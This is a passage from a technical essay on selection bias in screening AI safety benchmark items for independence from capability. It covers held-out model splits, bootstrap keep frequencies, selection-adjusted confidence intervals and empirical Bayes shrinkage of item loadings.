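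In his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on the paper, Efron agrees with a suggestion to use the overall rate to choose a list and the local rate to grade the cases on it. A builder with a few hundred models could do the same and publish each item with its local rate, so that users can apply a stricter cutoff.

### One pool can be much worse than the average

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but items screened on the same models have shared error. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gave a counterexample for two-sided tests of correlated, normally distributed results, in which the error rate is provably above 1.04% at a nominal level of 1%. Statisticians had believed for decades that the procedure controlled the error rate for such tests, however correlated. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate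 the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that the worst-case rate, as a multiple of the nominal level $q$, grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log(1/q)}$. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves an upper bound of order $q\log(1/q)$ on the rate itself, so a low enough nominal level still guarantees a low error rate.

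These results describe the average over many hypothetical datasets, but a benchmark builder has only one. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, measured how much the proportion of false discoveries varied across 1,000 datasets, which combined real noise from human liver samples with artificial effects in a tenth of 10,000 genes. At a level of 10%, the false proportion averaged 8.0%, below the promised 10%, but its standard deviation was 12.8 percentage points. It averaged 1.5% in the best fifth of the datasets and 27% in the worst fifth. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, call a procedure bursty if it usually produces no false discoveries but occasionally produces a great many. They found that this behaviour can be severe when many test results have strong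 correlations that extend across the whole dataset. Shared error in a screen also extends across the whole dataset, because every item is tested on the same models.

These studies tested whether an effect was present. In a screen where most candidates have positive loadings, nearly every decision depends on the one-sided test against $+\delta$. Lei notes that for one-sided tests, the average rate stays under control if the errors are never negatively correlated. Refusal items that load on the same safety trait roughly meet that condition, but a mixture of refusal and over-refusal items doesn't, because a trait that pushes refusal estimates down pushes over-refusal estimates up.

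The share of false keeps may vary even more from pool to pool under one-sided tests. Sun explains that a common shift in all the errors has little effect on two-sided tests, because gains on one side offset losses on the other. One-sided tests have no such offset, and shared error produces a common shift. In the earlier case where every item loads 0.4 on a safety trait, 81% of the items the plain band keeps are false keeps if the trait's chance correlation with capability is one standard error below zero, and 62% if it is one standard error above.

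Sun also estimated the false proportion in a single dataset by fitting the actual distribution of the noise, and the estimates correlated at 0.96 with the true values. The method relies on most cases having a true effect of exactly zero, so that any distortion of the noise shows up around a known centre. Candidate safety items have no known centre, so a builder could not tell a shift in the errors from a truly lower average loading.

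### When no item passes

One objection to an equivalence test is that it is useless with the number of models now available. Few safety studies have as many as 200 models, and a builder with 30 would end up with an empty benchmark. A screen that keeps 74 flat items among 300 may look better than one that keeps nothing.

*There is a party in my head and no one is invited*, a study of brain activity and solitude, tested many correlations for equivalence with a margin of 0.10, and none passed. Even estimates close to zero were too imprecise to rule out correlations of 0.10 or more. One estimate was −0.024, but its confidence interval ran from −0.193 to 0.146.

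The same reply applies to a capability screen. If no item passes, the builder doesn't know which items are flat, and dropping the test would not supply that knowledge. In his prostate data, Efron estimated that about 422 genes differed between the groups but could report only 51, because the others were mixed with too many null genes. Likewise, the builder may have good reason to think that about 74 of the 300 kept items are flat without being able to say which. The builder can still use the 300 items as a shortlist for testing on more models, but cannot publish them as items shown to be unrelated to capability.

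DESeq2, a program for comparing gene activity between conditions, applies the same standard. It is normally used to find genes that respond to a treatment, but it can also find genes that hardly respond. For the second use, Love, Huber and Anders (2014), in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, swap the null and alternative hypotheses. A gene with very few measurements then fails the test even if its estimated response is zero, because the uncertainty is too large to rule out a real response. The program also requires users to turn off its usual shrinkage of estimates towards zero, because shrinkage would assume in advance that responses are small.

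Such tests do leave some usable candidates when measurements are precise enough. Laboratories measure gene activity relative to reference genes, which ought to be equally active in every group of patients. A study of cells from lung fluid, *PSMB2 and RPL32 are suitable denominators to normalize gene expression profiles*, tested ten candidates with a margin of a twofold change. Only the two genes in its title passed in all the patient subgroups. GAPDH was among the least stable, though it is a traditional choice and a laboratory might well have kept using it without the test.

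The choice of margin can determine how many candidates pass. *Normalizing to GADPH jeopardises correct quantification of gene expression in ovarian tumours* found that one of 13 candidate genes passed in every subgroup at a twofold margin, and nine did at a threefold margin. A benchmark builder could also widen the margin until some items pass, but with 30 models it would have to be at least 0.31. An average unscreened candidate has a loading of 0.30, so a margin that wide would not rule it out.

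## Re-estimating the kept items on models that did not choose them

The builder in the running example can't tell which of the 300 kept items are flat, but can measure how flat such a set is on average. This requires held-out models, which played no part in choosing the items.

Results can change greatly on held-out models. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, chose small sets of benchmarks to predict a model's scores on all the others. One dataset had 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with about two thirds of the scores missing. Based on the correlations used to choose them, five benchmarks were expected to explain 76% of the variance in the other scores, but on held-out models their predictions were slightly worse than always guessing the average. On MMLU, where 5,452 models had nearly complete results, the expected figure was 92.1% and the held-out figure was 92.0%.

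### Choosing on one half, checking on the other

For a capability screen, the procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the model pool at random into a choosing half and a held-out half, with the same capability score for both.
2. Estimate the loadings of all 2,000 candidates on the choosing half and apply the keep band.
3. On the held-out half, estimate the loadings of the items just kept and average them. Then correlate the kept set's total score with the capability score.
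4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.

Each time the builder splits the models into random halves, the selection has to be redone from all 2,000 candidates. If the builder instead re-estimated the 300 items already selected using all 30 models, the halves would again give an average loading near 0.02. This is because an item's error on all 30 models is roughly the average of its errors on the two halves, and the screen has already picked items for which that average is negative.

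The procedure works because the held-out errors had no influence on the choice. Write $x_j = \lambda_j + e_j$ for the estimate on the choosing half and $x'_j = \lambda_j + e'_j$ for the estimate on the held-out half. Then

$$\mathrm{E}[x_j \mid \text{kept}] = \mathrm{E}[\lambda_j \mid \text{kept}] + \mathrm{E}[e_j \mid \text{kept}]$$

$$\mathrm{E}[x'_j \mid \text{kept}] = \mathrm{E}[\lambda_j \mid \text{kept}] + \mathrm{E}[e'_j]$$

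The last term is practically zero. In the running example, selection with 15 models keeps about 320 items, whose estimates average 0.01 and whose true loadings average 0.22. The errors in those estimates therefore average −0.21, and the estimates from held-out models should average 0.22.

Re-estimating on held-out models can't detect errors that recur on those models. If the builder collects one response per model, response noise lowers the expected estimate for the earlier item from its true correlation of 0.6 to 0.26 in both halves. A scorer that mistakes polite but harmful answers for safe ones will also do so in both halves. The total score reveals the dependence on capability that response noise hides, but it doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

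Errors can also carry over from one half to the other when related models appear in both. Smola tested this by holding out one model family at a time. On a collection of tests for text-embedding models, the recommended selection method explained 77% of the variance in random splits but 62% for unseen families, although it chose nearly the same tests. On MMLU the drop was only two points. Smola considers this an understatement because many fine-tuned models had names that hid their family, so they stayed among the training models. A builder should put whole families on one side of the split.

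### Splitting responses or items instead

Holding out half of a pool of 30 models leaves only 15 for selecting items and 15 for re-estimating them. One could instead use all 30 models for both steps and split their responses between the two. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to divide a single observation into independent parts that add up to the original. The method covers binomial counts, such as the number of safe responses out of ten.

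If a model passed an item seven times out of ten, the builder draws five of the ten responses at random. If four of those are passes, the other five contain three. As long as the responses were independent, 4/5 and 3/5 are independent measurements of the same pass rate. This binomial thinning also works on published counts, since the builder can simulate the draw without seeing the individual responses, but it requires at least two responses from each model to each item.

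*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that data thinning and ordinary sample splitting are special cases of one principle. For a screen, they differ in practice because splitting the responses leaves the error from the draw of models in both parts, as in the questionnaire study with 25 models. In the running example, nearly all of the false flatness would therefore appear in both parts.

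A response split can reveal only the error caused by response noise, so it would reveal more if the data were noisier. For a flat item with ten responses per model and a reliability of 0.70, as in the earlier example, response noise causes about 30% of the error variance in the estimated loading. The split is more useful for estimating reliability. The correlation across models between the two sets of pass rates shows how much of an item's variance is noise, which must be known to correct for attenuation.

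Splitting the items doesn't reduce the selection bias. If the builder divides 2,000 candidates in half and screens each half on the same 30 models, each screen keeps about 150 items with an average estimated correlation of 0.02. The two averages agree because both have the same bias.

### What a split costs

Splitting the models removes the selection bias but leaves fewer models for choosing the items. With 15 models instead of 30, the standard error of a typical loading rises from 0.17 to 0.24 and the shrinkage factor falls from 0.44 to 0.28. An item estimated at zero then has an expected loading of 0.22 instead of 0.17. The check therefore tests a worse screen than the one the builder will finally use.

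The last column of the table gives the typical shared error in the held-out average, assuming as before that every item loads 0.4 on a common safety trait.

| Models choosing | Models held out | Expected loading at an estimate of 0 | Average true loading of kept items | Shared error of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
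| 30 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.18 | no check |

Letting more models choose brings the check closer to the final screen, but makes it less precise.

Averaging over 320 items doesn't reduce the error they share, which with 15 held-out models is typically $0.4/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.11$. A set with a true average correlation of 0.22 could easily show an average anywhere from 0.01 to 0.43, and in about one split out of eight its average would fall inside the keep band. The estimate for the total score is no more precise. Its expected correlation with capability is about 0.48, with a 95% interval on 15 models from −0.04 to 0.80. The builder would need 65 held-out models to reduce the shared error to 0.05.

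Published checks can be much weaker than this. *Benchmark^2* tested its selected questions on three held-out Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models' ranks changed by an average of 0 places in mathematics and up to 1.3 places in knowledge tests, which the paper describes as strong generalization. Three sizes of one model are easy to rank, and a correlation computed on three models would have a standard error of about 0.7.

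The builder can get more out of 15 models by comparing the kept items with all the candidates. If the items load about equally on the safety trait, shared error moves both averages by the same amount and cancels from the difference. In the running example, the kept items would average 0.29 less than the candidates on the choosing half, but only 0.08 less on the held-out half. The ratio of the two differences, 0.28, estimates the shrinkage factor for 15 models. Psychologists predict the reliability of a test twice as long with the Spearman–Brown formula, which here predicts the factor for twice as many models:

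$$B_{30} \approx \frac{2 \times 0.28}{1 + 0.28} \approx 0.44$$

The builder would then know that the final screen, which uses all 30 models to select items, removes a little under half of the dependence it appears to remove. How much dependence remains is less certain, because the estimate of the candidates' average loading still has a shared error of about 0.07.

### Why fifty splits are not fifty tests

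Repeating the split removes the luck of one particular division but adds no new models. All fifty held-out averages come from the same 30 models, so the shared error of their mean can't fall below what a pool of 30 allows, which is again about 0.07. If the fifty averages were independent, that error would be only $0.11/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.015$.

Smola had the same problem with 50 overlapping splits and used a correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio. For $n$ splits whose results have standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, with $n_{\text{val}}$ held-out models and $n_{\text{tr}}$ choosing models, the half-width of the interval is

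$$t\,\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n_{\text{val}}}{n_{\text{tr}}}}$$

The naive formula has only $1/n$ under the square root. Smola held out a tenth of the models in each split, which made the corrected interval 2.6 times as wide as the naive one. Splitting the models into equal halves would make it about seven times as wide, hardly narrower than an interval from a single split.

### SIREN, a repeated-split method for tuned prompts

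The nearest worked-out method in AI evaluation deals with a different choice. Developers often try many prompts on a benchmark and report the score of the best one, which is likely to be too high because the winner was partly lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol called SIREN for reporting scores after such a search:

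1. Search for good prompts on one set of questions, then freeze a shortlist.
2. Divide a separate set of questions at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every prompt on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
4. Apply those weights to the prompts' scores on the held-out half.
5. Repeat for ten random splits and average.

With $S_{rk}$ for the score of prompt $k$ on the scoring half of split $r$, and $T_{rk}$ for its score on the held-out half, the reported figure is

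$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k} q_{rk}\,T_{rk}, \qquad q_{rk} = \frac{e^{S_{rk}}}{\sum_l e^{S_{rl}}}$$

To estimate the confidence interval, SIREN recomputes the result 2,000 times with random weights on the questions and measures how much it varies. This accounts for each question's effect on both the held-out scores and the prompt weights. The proof that the intervals are valid assumes that the questions are independent draws from one population, that they far outnumber the prompts, and that the prompt weights change smoothly with the scores. In simulations where several prompts were nearly tied, intervals for a rule that simply picked the best prompt covered the truth as little as 89.8% of the time instead of 95%, while coverage with smooth weights stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

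Zhang and colleagues tried the protocol on 11 open-weight models with mathematics and law questions. Depending on the subject and search method, the winning prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. That comparison favors SIREN, because the reference value is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting. With scores between 0 and 1, a prompt that gets 40% right receives only 1.1 times the weight of one that gets 30% right, so the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlist. When they compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Chance had inflated the winner's score very little, since the developers in this experiment were choosing among only six to ten prompts on more than 1,000 questions.

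A capability screen has those proportions reversed, with 2,000 items to choose from and 30 models to judge them by. To adapt SIREN, the builder would have to split and reweight models instead of questions. The keep band would also have to go, because an item's weight drops from 1 to 0 at exactly 0.10. A smooth replacement could be

$$w_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{r_j^2}{2 \times 0.10^2}\right)$$

which gives an item full weight at an estimate of zero, 0.61 at 0.10 and almost nothing at 0.30. The benchmark score would then be a weighted average. The frozen shortlist would be the full list of candidates, drawn up before any of the 30 models had influenced it. Even so, the proof wouldn't carry over, because it keeps the number of options fixed while the number of independent units grows, and related models aren't independent draws. The order of steps is worth copying, but the intervals would need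 testing in simulations first.

### When the held-out estimates are biased too

Held-out data remove a winner's curse only if the held-out estimates are unbiased. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show that when analysts use one predictive model to choose decisions and a second model, fitted to separate data, to evaluate them, the estimated gains can still be too large.

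One of their examples assigns refugees to two cities, A and B. A characteristic $x$ raises a person's outcome by $b$ per unit in both cities, so the choice of city makes no difference. Almost everyone in the past data went to B, which makes it hard to tell a general effect of $x$ from an effect specific to B. Ridge regression, which stabilises its estimates by shrinking them towards zero, assigns $b/2$ to the general effect and $b/2$ to the effect specific to B. The fitted model therefore predicts that everyone with a negative $x$ would do better in A. A second ridge regression on fresh data splits the effect the same way, so it wrongly estimates that sending these people to A would produce a gain of about $0.2b$ per person.

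They also simulated a realistic refugee programme with 43 locations, in which no assignment could raise employment, yet standard methods reported gains of around 60%. Refitting the evaluation model didn't reliably remove these false gains. The refitted models in that simulation used resampled versions of the original data, so the ridge example is better evidence about separate samples. Bastani and colleagues agree that combining unbiased estimates with sample splitting avoids the problem.

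The four-step procedure above uses plain correlations, which are nearly unbiased apart from attenuation, so regularisation is not a problem there. It becomes a problem if the builder shrinks the held-out loadings. Suppose the builder applies a prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.15, to the estimates from 15 held-out models. The prior multiplies each estimate by about 0.28, which reduces the kept set's average from 0.22 to 0.06. That is well inside the keep band, and using more splits won't correct the bias.

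Rivera and colleagues used the same priors in both halves of their split-half comparison. These shared priors may have pulled both fits towards the same values, which would explain some of the improvement over the 28% and 38% retained without priors. This problem affects their test of short benchmarks less, because that test compared predictions with the actual full scores of unseen models. A builder can use shrunken loadings to choose items, but should check the chosen items with plain correlations and the total score.

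### Models released after the items were frozen

The strongest test is to publish the list of kept items and then run those items on models released later. Nobody could have used these models to choose the items, even by accident, and they are the models the benchmark is meant for.

Randomly splitting models into selection and test sets can overstate how well the selected items will work on later models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used 30 models to choose 5% of a benchmark's questions, and used those questions to predict other models' full scores more accurately than earlier methods did. But Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks and found that accuracy fell markedly when the new models were stronger than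 those used for training.

Later models also differ from older ones as a group, which makes the result hard to interpret. Smola used 30 older models to choose five benchmarks from HELM Lite, a general test suite, and predicted the scores of 61 later models. The selection explained 72% of the variance, slightly more than the 69% in random splits of the same sizes. But part of that figure came from predicting that the later models as a group would score differently from the older ones. Measured against the later models' own average, the figure fell to 37%, about 31 points below the same measure in random splits.

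A capability screen is subject to the same confound. If developers improve their safety training in the same year that models become more capable, the correlation across old and new models will rise even if capability has no effect on the items. Computing the correlation among the new models alone avoids this, but those models may be closer together in capability, which lowers the correlation. If the spread of capability were half as wide, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to about 0.21. The slope of pass rate on capability would not change, so the builder should report it as well.

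Running the unscreened candidates on the new models can help separate selection bias from a real change, because selection bias affects only the kept items. In the running example, if nothing real had changed, the kept items' average loading would rise from 0.02 to 0.18 and the candidates' average would stay at 0.30. Suppose instead that every item also depends more on capability in the new models, which raises its loading by 0.10. The kept items would then average 0.28 and the candidates 0.40. The candidates' rise of 0.10 measures the real change, and subtracting it from the kept items' rise of 0.26 leaves 0.16 due to selection bias. This works only if the real change affects both groups of items equally. The builder also has to store the rejected items and pay to run them on every new model.

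## Bootstrapping the screening step

Splitting a pool of 30 models leaves few models on either side. The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample, avoids the split by drawing new pools from the existing one. For a capability screen, it works like this:

1. Draw 30 models at random from the pool of 30, putting each one back before the next draw. Some models then appear twice or more, and others not at all.
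2. Take each drawn model's whole row of results, so that all items use the same draw.
3. Recompute the estimated loadings of all 2,000 candidates and apply the keep band again.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or so, and record which items the screen keeps each time.

Using a separate draw for each item would make the results look too stable, because the errors that items share would average out.

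The bootstrap doesn't remove the selection bias. Resampling treats the original pool as the population, so an item's resampled loadings centre on its estimate from that pool, including its estimation error. For an item estimated at zero in the running example, the resampled loadings have a standard deviation of about 0.19 around zero, and the ordinary 95% percentile interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.36. Half of them are negative, but the item's true loading has an expected value of 0.17 and only about a 7% chance of being negative.

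That interval is wide enough to contain the true loading most of the time, but the interval for the kept set's average loading is not. If the builder freezes the 300 kept items and resamples the models, the interval for the average is about 0.00 to 0.04, while the true average is 0.18. If every item also loads 0.4 on a common safety trait, the interval widens to about −0.13 to 0.17, which still narrowly excludes the true average.

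### Keep frequency

An item's keep frequency is the share of resamples in which the screen keeps it. In the running example, it is about 41% for an item with an estimated correlation of zero and 11% for one with an estimate of 0.30. Even items estimated at zero fail the screen in most resamples, so the kept set depends heavily on which models were in the pool.

Keeping only the items with the highest keep frequencies amounts to using a narrower band, because an item's keep frequency depends almost entirely on its estimate. The 300 kept items all have frequencies between 36% and 41%, with the lowest at the edge of the band, where the estimate is 0.10. A threshold just under 40% is equivalent to halving the band to ±0.05, which hardly lowers the average true loading.

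Selection frequencies are more informative with more models. An item with an estimated correlation of zero is kept in 68% of resamples with 100 models and 90% with about 272. About 272 models is also the smallest pool in which such an item can pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, because a 90% selection frequency and a pass on the test both require 90% of the estimate's likely range to fit inside the band.

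*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned selection frequencies into a formal method. They run a selection procedure on about 100 random halves of the data and keep the variables selected in a large share of the halves, with the cutoff typically between 60% and 90%. They use halves because they behave much like bootstrap resamples. In one test, they took measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples and shuffled all but six genes, which made the others noise. A standard regression method, tuned in the usual way, selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were all unshuffled, and a version with extra randomness ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one.

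Their theorem limits the expected number of false selections, $\mathrm{E}(V)$. If the procedure selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average from half the data, and the frequency threshold is $\pi$, then

$$\mathrm{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

The bound is only meaningful if the threshold $\pi$ is above one half. With 30 models, a reasonably well-measured item is unlikely to reach such a threshold, so the method would return an almost empty set. With 300 models, roughly 30 items would pass a threshold of 90%. About four of them would be false keeps, although the bound would allow 29.

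The theorem also requires all the noise variables to be interchangeable, and a screen doesn't meet that condition, though it does meet the requirement to do no worse than random guessing. For a screen, the noise variables are the items outside the keep band, and they are far from interchangeable. On a pool of 30, the screen keeps an item with a true loading of 0.11 about 35% of the time and one with a true loading of 0.40 about 3% of the time.

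Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed this condition by drawing the halves in complementary pairs. Their bound applies to variables that the procedure rarely selects, whether or not those variables are noise. That helps little here, because a low selection probability hardly distinguishes a truly flat item from one with a loading of 0.20. A screen on 15 models keeps the first 29% of the time and the second about 23% of the time. They also report that bootstrap resamples give very similar selection frequencies to half-samples, but most of their proofs don't cover the bootstrap. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) adds that subsamples of any size other than half would need a new bound.

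### Measuring the bias on the left-out models

The bootstrap is better at estimating the average bias. Each resample omits a given model with probability $(1-1/30)^{30} \approx 0.36$, so it leaves out about 11 of the 30 models. The builder can choose items on the resample and then measure their correlation with capability on those 11.

In the running example, the items chosen on a resample have an average estimated loading of 0.01 on that resample and 0.22 on the left-out models, a difference of 0.21. The actual bias of the final screen is only 0.16, because the screen uses 30 distinct models, while a resample has about as much information as 15, since its repeated models add no new evidence. The Spearman–Brown formula can correct for this, as it does when the pool is split in half.

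A common shortcut is to measure the chosen items on the full pool instead of the left-out models. This gives an average of 0.11 and an apparent bias of 0.10, which is too low because most models in the full pool were also used to choose the items.

Using the left-out models is much like using repeated half-splits, with the same limit on precision. The main advantage is convenience, because the same resamples also provide each item's keep frequency.

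### Intervals that allow for selection

Statisticians have developed intervals that remain valid after selection, but most were designed for cases where the largest estimate is selected, and this screen selects estimates near zero.

The method of Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli is the easiest to apply. It limits the false coverage rate, the average share of reported intervals that miss the true value. As *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes it, an analyst who selects some of $K$ parameters gives each selected one an interval at confidence level

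$$1 - \alpha\,\frac{R}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses and $R$ is at most the number selected. For a simple rule such as a keep band, $R$ is the number selected. With 300 of 2,000 items kept and $\alpha = 0.05$, the level is 99.25%, and the interval for an item estimated at zero widens to about −0.47 to 0.47.

The benefit is clearest in an extreme case where all 2,000 candidates have a true loading of 0.50. About 19 would pass the screen by luck. Their ordinary 95% intervals would all miss 0.50, but the corrected intervals, at a level of 99.95%, would all contain it. There is less to correct in the running example, because the true loadings are close enough together that ordinary intervals miss only about 5% of the time, though nearly always by being too low.

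Widening an interval equally on both sides doesn't correct that bias. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) describes a similar problem with selecting the largest estimates, where intervals have the right coverage on average but miss the true value too often for the highest-ranked parameters. The guarantee also depends on how the errors are related, which is a concern when refusal and over-refusal items share a safety trait. A newer variant works under any dependence and any selection rule, but it requires a special kind of interval that is usually wider.

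*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) studies the option with the largest estimate, such as the most successful of 13 job-training sites. In simulations based on those sites, ordinary 95% intervals covered the winner's true effect only about 80% of the time. The paper's conditional method accounts for the fact that the winner's estimate must have exceeded the runner-up's. It replaces the normal distribution of the winner's estimate with one cut off at the runner-up's estimate, and the interval contains the true values compatible with the winner's estimate under that cut-off distribution.

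Their worked-out results also cover a single option compared with a fixed threshold, and companion papers cover the option with the largest absolute value and lower-ranked options. Other rules must be worked out case by case. This is fairly simple for a rule that keeps items with estimates between −0.10 and 0.10 if the item's error is roughly normal, because the screen depends only on the item's own estimate, and the distribution of that estimate is cut off at those two values.

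The resulting intervals are almost useless with 30 models. For an item estimated at zero, the interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.88, and for one estimated at 0.08, from about −0.42 to almost 1. The screening band is narrower than the standard error, so an estimate inside it is weak evidence of where the true loading lies. The method's point estimates are equally unstable, since an estimate of zero stays at zero but one of 0.02 becomes 0.16.

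This is a known weakness. According to *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020), Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb proved that such intervals have infinite expected length whenever the distribution is cut off on at least one side. Here, the interval fills the possible range instead, because a correlation can't exceed 1. *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (2018) notes that the intervals can still often be short. This happens when one option is a clear winner, but a band narrower than the standard error has no equivalent of a clear winner.

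Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid interval by default, which keeps the conditional interval within a wide interval that holds for all options at once. When they selected neighbourhoods by estimated economic mobility, ordinary intervals were 1.13 percentile points wide on average, hybrid ones 3.58 and conditional ones 21.46. For the item estimated at zero, a hybrid interval could extend no further than about −0.72 to 0.72. Another remedy is to add randomness to the selection, as *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) does for the top few options. A builder who did this would get shorter intervals but a noisier screen.

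Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024), in *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Economic Mobility*, construct confidence intervals for many selected options together, provided that the rule selects a fixed range of ranks. They make a one-sided cutoff meet this requirement by adding copies of the cutoff to the list of estimates. The same method should work for a keep band if the builder adds 2,000 copies of each edge, because the items inside the band then always fall between ranks 2,001 and 4,000. In the paper's simulations, the intervals were up to 27% shorter than those that protect against every possible selection.

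The method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) allows any dependence between the errors. It tests which sets of true values are compatible with the data. Its intervals remain valid for an item near zero, but they are most precise for the items with the highest loadings, which the builder has already dropped. Reversing the signs would favour the most negative loadings instead. Zrnic and Fithian also note that plain simultaneous intervals, which cover all the candidates at once, are valid for any choice made after seeing the data. With a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 items, the interval for an item estimated at zero would run from about −0.67 to 0.67.

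| Method | Valid for a band around zero? | 95% interval for an item estimated at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | No | −0.36 to 0.36 |
| False coverage rate | Yes, on average over the kept items | −0.47 to 0.47 |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni) | Yes, for all items at once | −0.67 to 0.67 |
| Conditional | Yes, once adapted to the band | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| Flexible method | Yes, but precise only for the highest loadings | not worked out for a band |

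All the intervals in the table are centred on zero because these methods are designed to be valid for any true loadings. They don't use the fact that most candidates depend on capability.

### Resampling whole model families

An ordinary bootstrap treats the 30 models as independent. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, resampled families instead. Each time they drew a family, they included all its models.

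This widens the intervals because relatives tend to be unusual in the same way. With families of equal size $m$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between relatives' contributions to the estimate, the variance grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If the 30 models in the running example were ten families of three, and $\rho$ were 0.25, the factor would be 1.5 and the pool would carry as much information as 20 independent models. The standard error of a typical loading would rise from 0.17 to 0.21, and the keep frequency of an item estimated at zero would fall from 41% to 34%. Resampling single models would not capture these changes, because it breaks up the families. As with a split, the models left out should be whole families.

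Desai and colleagues used 5,000 family resamples to test whether some benchmarks were mislabeled. They compared each benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks of its own kind to its average correlation with those of another kind, ignoring signs. BBQ accuracy is nominally a measure of bias, but its average correlation was 0.15 stronger with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (interval 0.07 to 0.23). For DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, the average correlation was 0.14 stronger with knowledge tests than with other bias tests (interval 0.05 to 0.24).

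These intervals account for the draw of families but not for the selection of benchmarks. This is not a problem for BBQ, because the suspicion about it came from earlier research. But Desai and colleagues chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair because it correlated strongly with knowledge in the same data, so its difference of 0.14 is probably somewhat too high.

In another analysis they resampled items instead of models. They measured how much better two separate traits predicted the responses to a pair of benchmarks than one shared trait did. For safety benchmarks with the same label, the average gain was 0.0323, with an interval from 0.0319 to 0.0326. The interval is narrow because it only reflects how the result would change with other items and the same 53 models. Someone building a capability screen needs to know how the result would change with other models, so resampling items would give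 them false confidence.

### Near-constant items and very small pools

The bootstrap is very unreliable for items that nearly every model passes. Suppose that 29 of the 30 models pass an item, and the one that fails has average capability. The failing model is missing from 36% of resamples. Every model in those resamples passes the item, so its correlation with capability is undefined. In the other resamples, the correlation is almost always close to zero, and the screen keeps the item about 98% of the time.

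Even if the builder counts the undefined cases as rejections, the item's keep frequency is 62%, enough to pass a stability-selection threshold of 60%. A well-measured item with an estimated correlation of zero reaches only 41%. A frequency threshold would therefore fill the benchmark with items about which the pool contains almost no information. The bootstrap can only repeat the one failure in the pool, so it cannot show which other models might fail in a new pool.

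The builder therefore has to remove such items before resampling. Desai and colleagues did this for whole benchmarks, excluding four on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible range.

Very small pools cause similar problems for every item. With 13 models, a typical resample contains only eight or nine different models, and a correlation computed on so few models has a standard error of about 0.5. A single unusual model is missing from 35% of the resamples and appears at least twice in 26%, so the resampled loadings can form separate clusters depending on how often it was drawn. Percentile intervals also tend to be too short with so few models. Drawing more resamples smooths the histogram but adds no information, because they all come from the same 13 models.

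## Shrinkage estimates of item loadings

Selection-adjusted intervals for one item don't use the estimates for the other 1,999 candidates. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the distribution of true loadings from all 2,000 estimates and use it as a prior, the starting belief about any one item's loading. Combining the prior with the item's own estimate gives a posterior distribution for that loading.

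With normal distributions, the correction takes four steps:

1. Average the estimated loadings of all the candidates, including those the screen rejects. This estimates $\mu$.
2. Compute the variance of the estimates and subtract the error variance $s^2$. The remainder estimates $\tau^2$, and a negative remainder counts as zero.
3. Compute the shrinkage factor $B$ from these two variances.
4. Move each estimate $x_j$ towards the average, which gives the corrected loading

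$$\hat\lambda_j = \hat\mu + \hat B\,(x_j - \hat\mu)$$

In the running example $\hat\mu$ is 0.30 and $\hat B$ is 0.44, so an estimate of 0 becomes 0.17 and an estimate of 0.60 becomes 0.43.

The correction requires the estimates for the rejected items too. The estimates for the 300 kept items alone have a mean of 0.02 and a variance of about 0.003, far below the error variance of 0.029, so step 2 gives a $\tau^2$ of zero and every corrected loading comes out at 0.02. A builder who wants others to be able to correct the loadings therefore has to publish the estimates for all 2,000 candidates.

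The James–Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, is closely related. For $n$ estimates with equal error variance, the version that shrinks towards the average is

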